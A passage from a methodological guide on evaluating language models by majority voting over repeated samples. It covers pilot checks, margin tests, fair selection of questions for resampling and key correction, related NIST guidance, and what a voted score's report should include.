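1. Read some of the outputs and check that the program extracts and merges answers correctly.
2. Plot single-sample accuracy and maj@k against k, using the average over all groups of k.
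3. For each question, find the two most common answers and check whether the gap between them is clear. As a rough test, the lead should be more than twice the square root of their combined votes. A 30–14 split passes, because the lead of 16 exceeds 13.3, but a 25–18 split does not.
4. Use the answer key to sort the questions with a clear leader by whether the leader is correct.

Suppose that, with 64 answers sampled for each of 100 questions, the correct answer clearly leads on 62 questions, a wrong answer clearly leads on 21, and the top two answers are too close to call on 17. If the clear leaders are the model's most probable answers, majority-vote accuracy will approach a limit between 62% and 79% as k grows. A flat accuracy curve wouldn't reveal this range, because gains and losses on the close questions can cancel out. Raising the number of answers from 64 to 256 on the 17 close questions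 takes 3,264 more answers, compared with 19,200 for all 100.

Evaluators should choose the questions for extra sampling by how close the vote is, not by whether it is correct. If they draw more answers only where the vote is wrong, the model's score can rise but not fall.

The next step depends on what the pilot shows:

| Pilot result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Top two answers are close on many questions | Draw more answers to those questions |
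| A wrong answer clearly leads and the key is right | Keep the question, and try a verifier or fine-tuning to look for hidden ability |
| The key is wrong or the question is ambiguous | Repair or replace the question |
| Nearly every vote is correct | Use harder questions, or measure how often the model is right every time |
| The score is near the guessing baseline | Shuffle the options, add more, or ask for open-ended answers |
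| Many outputs contain no usable answer | Fix the prompt or the extraction program before voting |

If evaluators look for errors only in the questions that a model gets wrong, their corrections will tend to raise its score. They should also check a random sample of the other questions by the same standard, and rescore every model on the revised set.

Official guidance supports much of this procedure. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It notes that the choice between pass@k, majority-of-N and an average over trials affects what an evaluation measures. It recommends documenting that choice, doing small runs before a full one, and keeping complete logs. It leaves the tie rule and the number of samples per vote to the evaluator.

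The guidance suggests exploring with two to five questions, then, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and computing the final score on the other 20–30%. These percentages would work poorly for a small benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, they would leave about 40 to 60 questions for the final test, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 6.5 to 8 percentage points. Tuning only a few settings, such as temperature and prompt, needs far fewer questions.

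The document builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary.

### What to report

The evaluator should fix the temperature, the vote size and the counting rules before running the final questions. A reader then needs the following information to interpret a voted score or compare it with another:

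| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | Average over all samples, with the greedy score listed separately if there is one |
| maj@k | The value of k, the number of answers in the log, and whether a plurality is enough to win |
| pass@k | Only where users would have a verifier, with a description of what it checks |
| Sampling settings | Model version, prompt, temperature, any limit on unlikely tokens, and reasoning effort |
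| Counting rules | How the program handles ties, invalid outputs and equivalent answers |
| Guessing baseline | The score of a random guesser under the same counting rules |
| Error bars | Whether they apply to these questions only or to similar questions as well |
| Selection | How many settings the evaluator tried, and on which questions |
| Cost | Total tokens or money, including any verifier or second model |

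Repeated sampling can use many tokens even on a small benchmark. Drawing 32 answers of 10,000 tokens each to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond takes about 63 million tokens.

Alongside these figures, evaluators can publish how often the model gave each answer to each question. These counts take little space, and evaluators can replace the answers with arbitrary labels if the benchmark is private. Other researchers could then recalculate the score for a vote over any smaller number of samples, or with a different tie-breaking rule, without running the model again.
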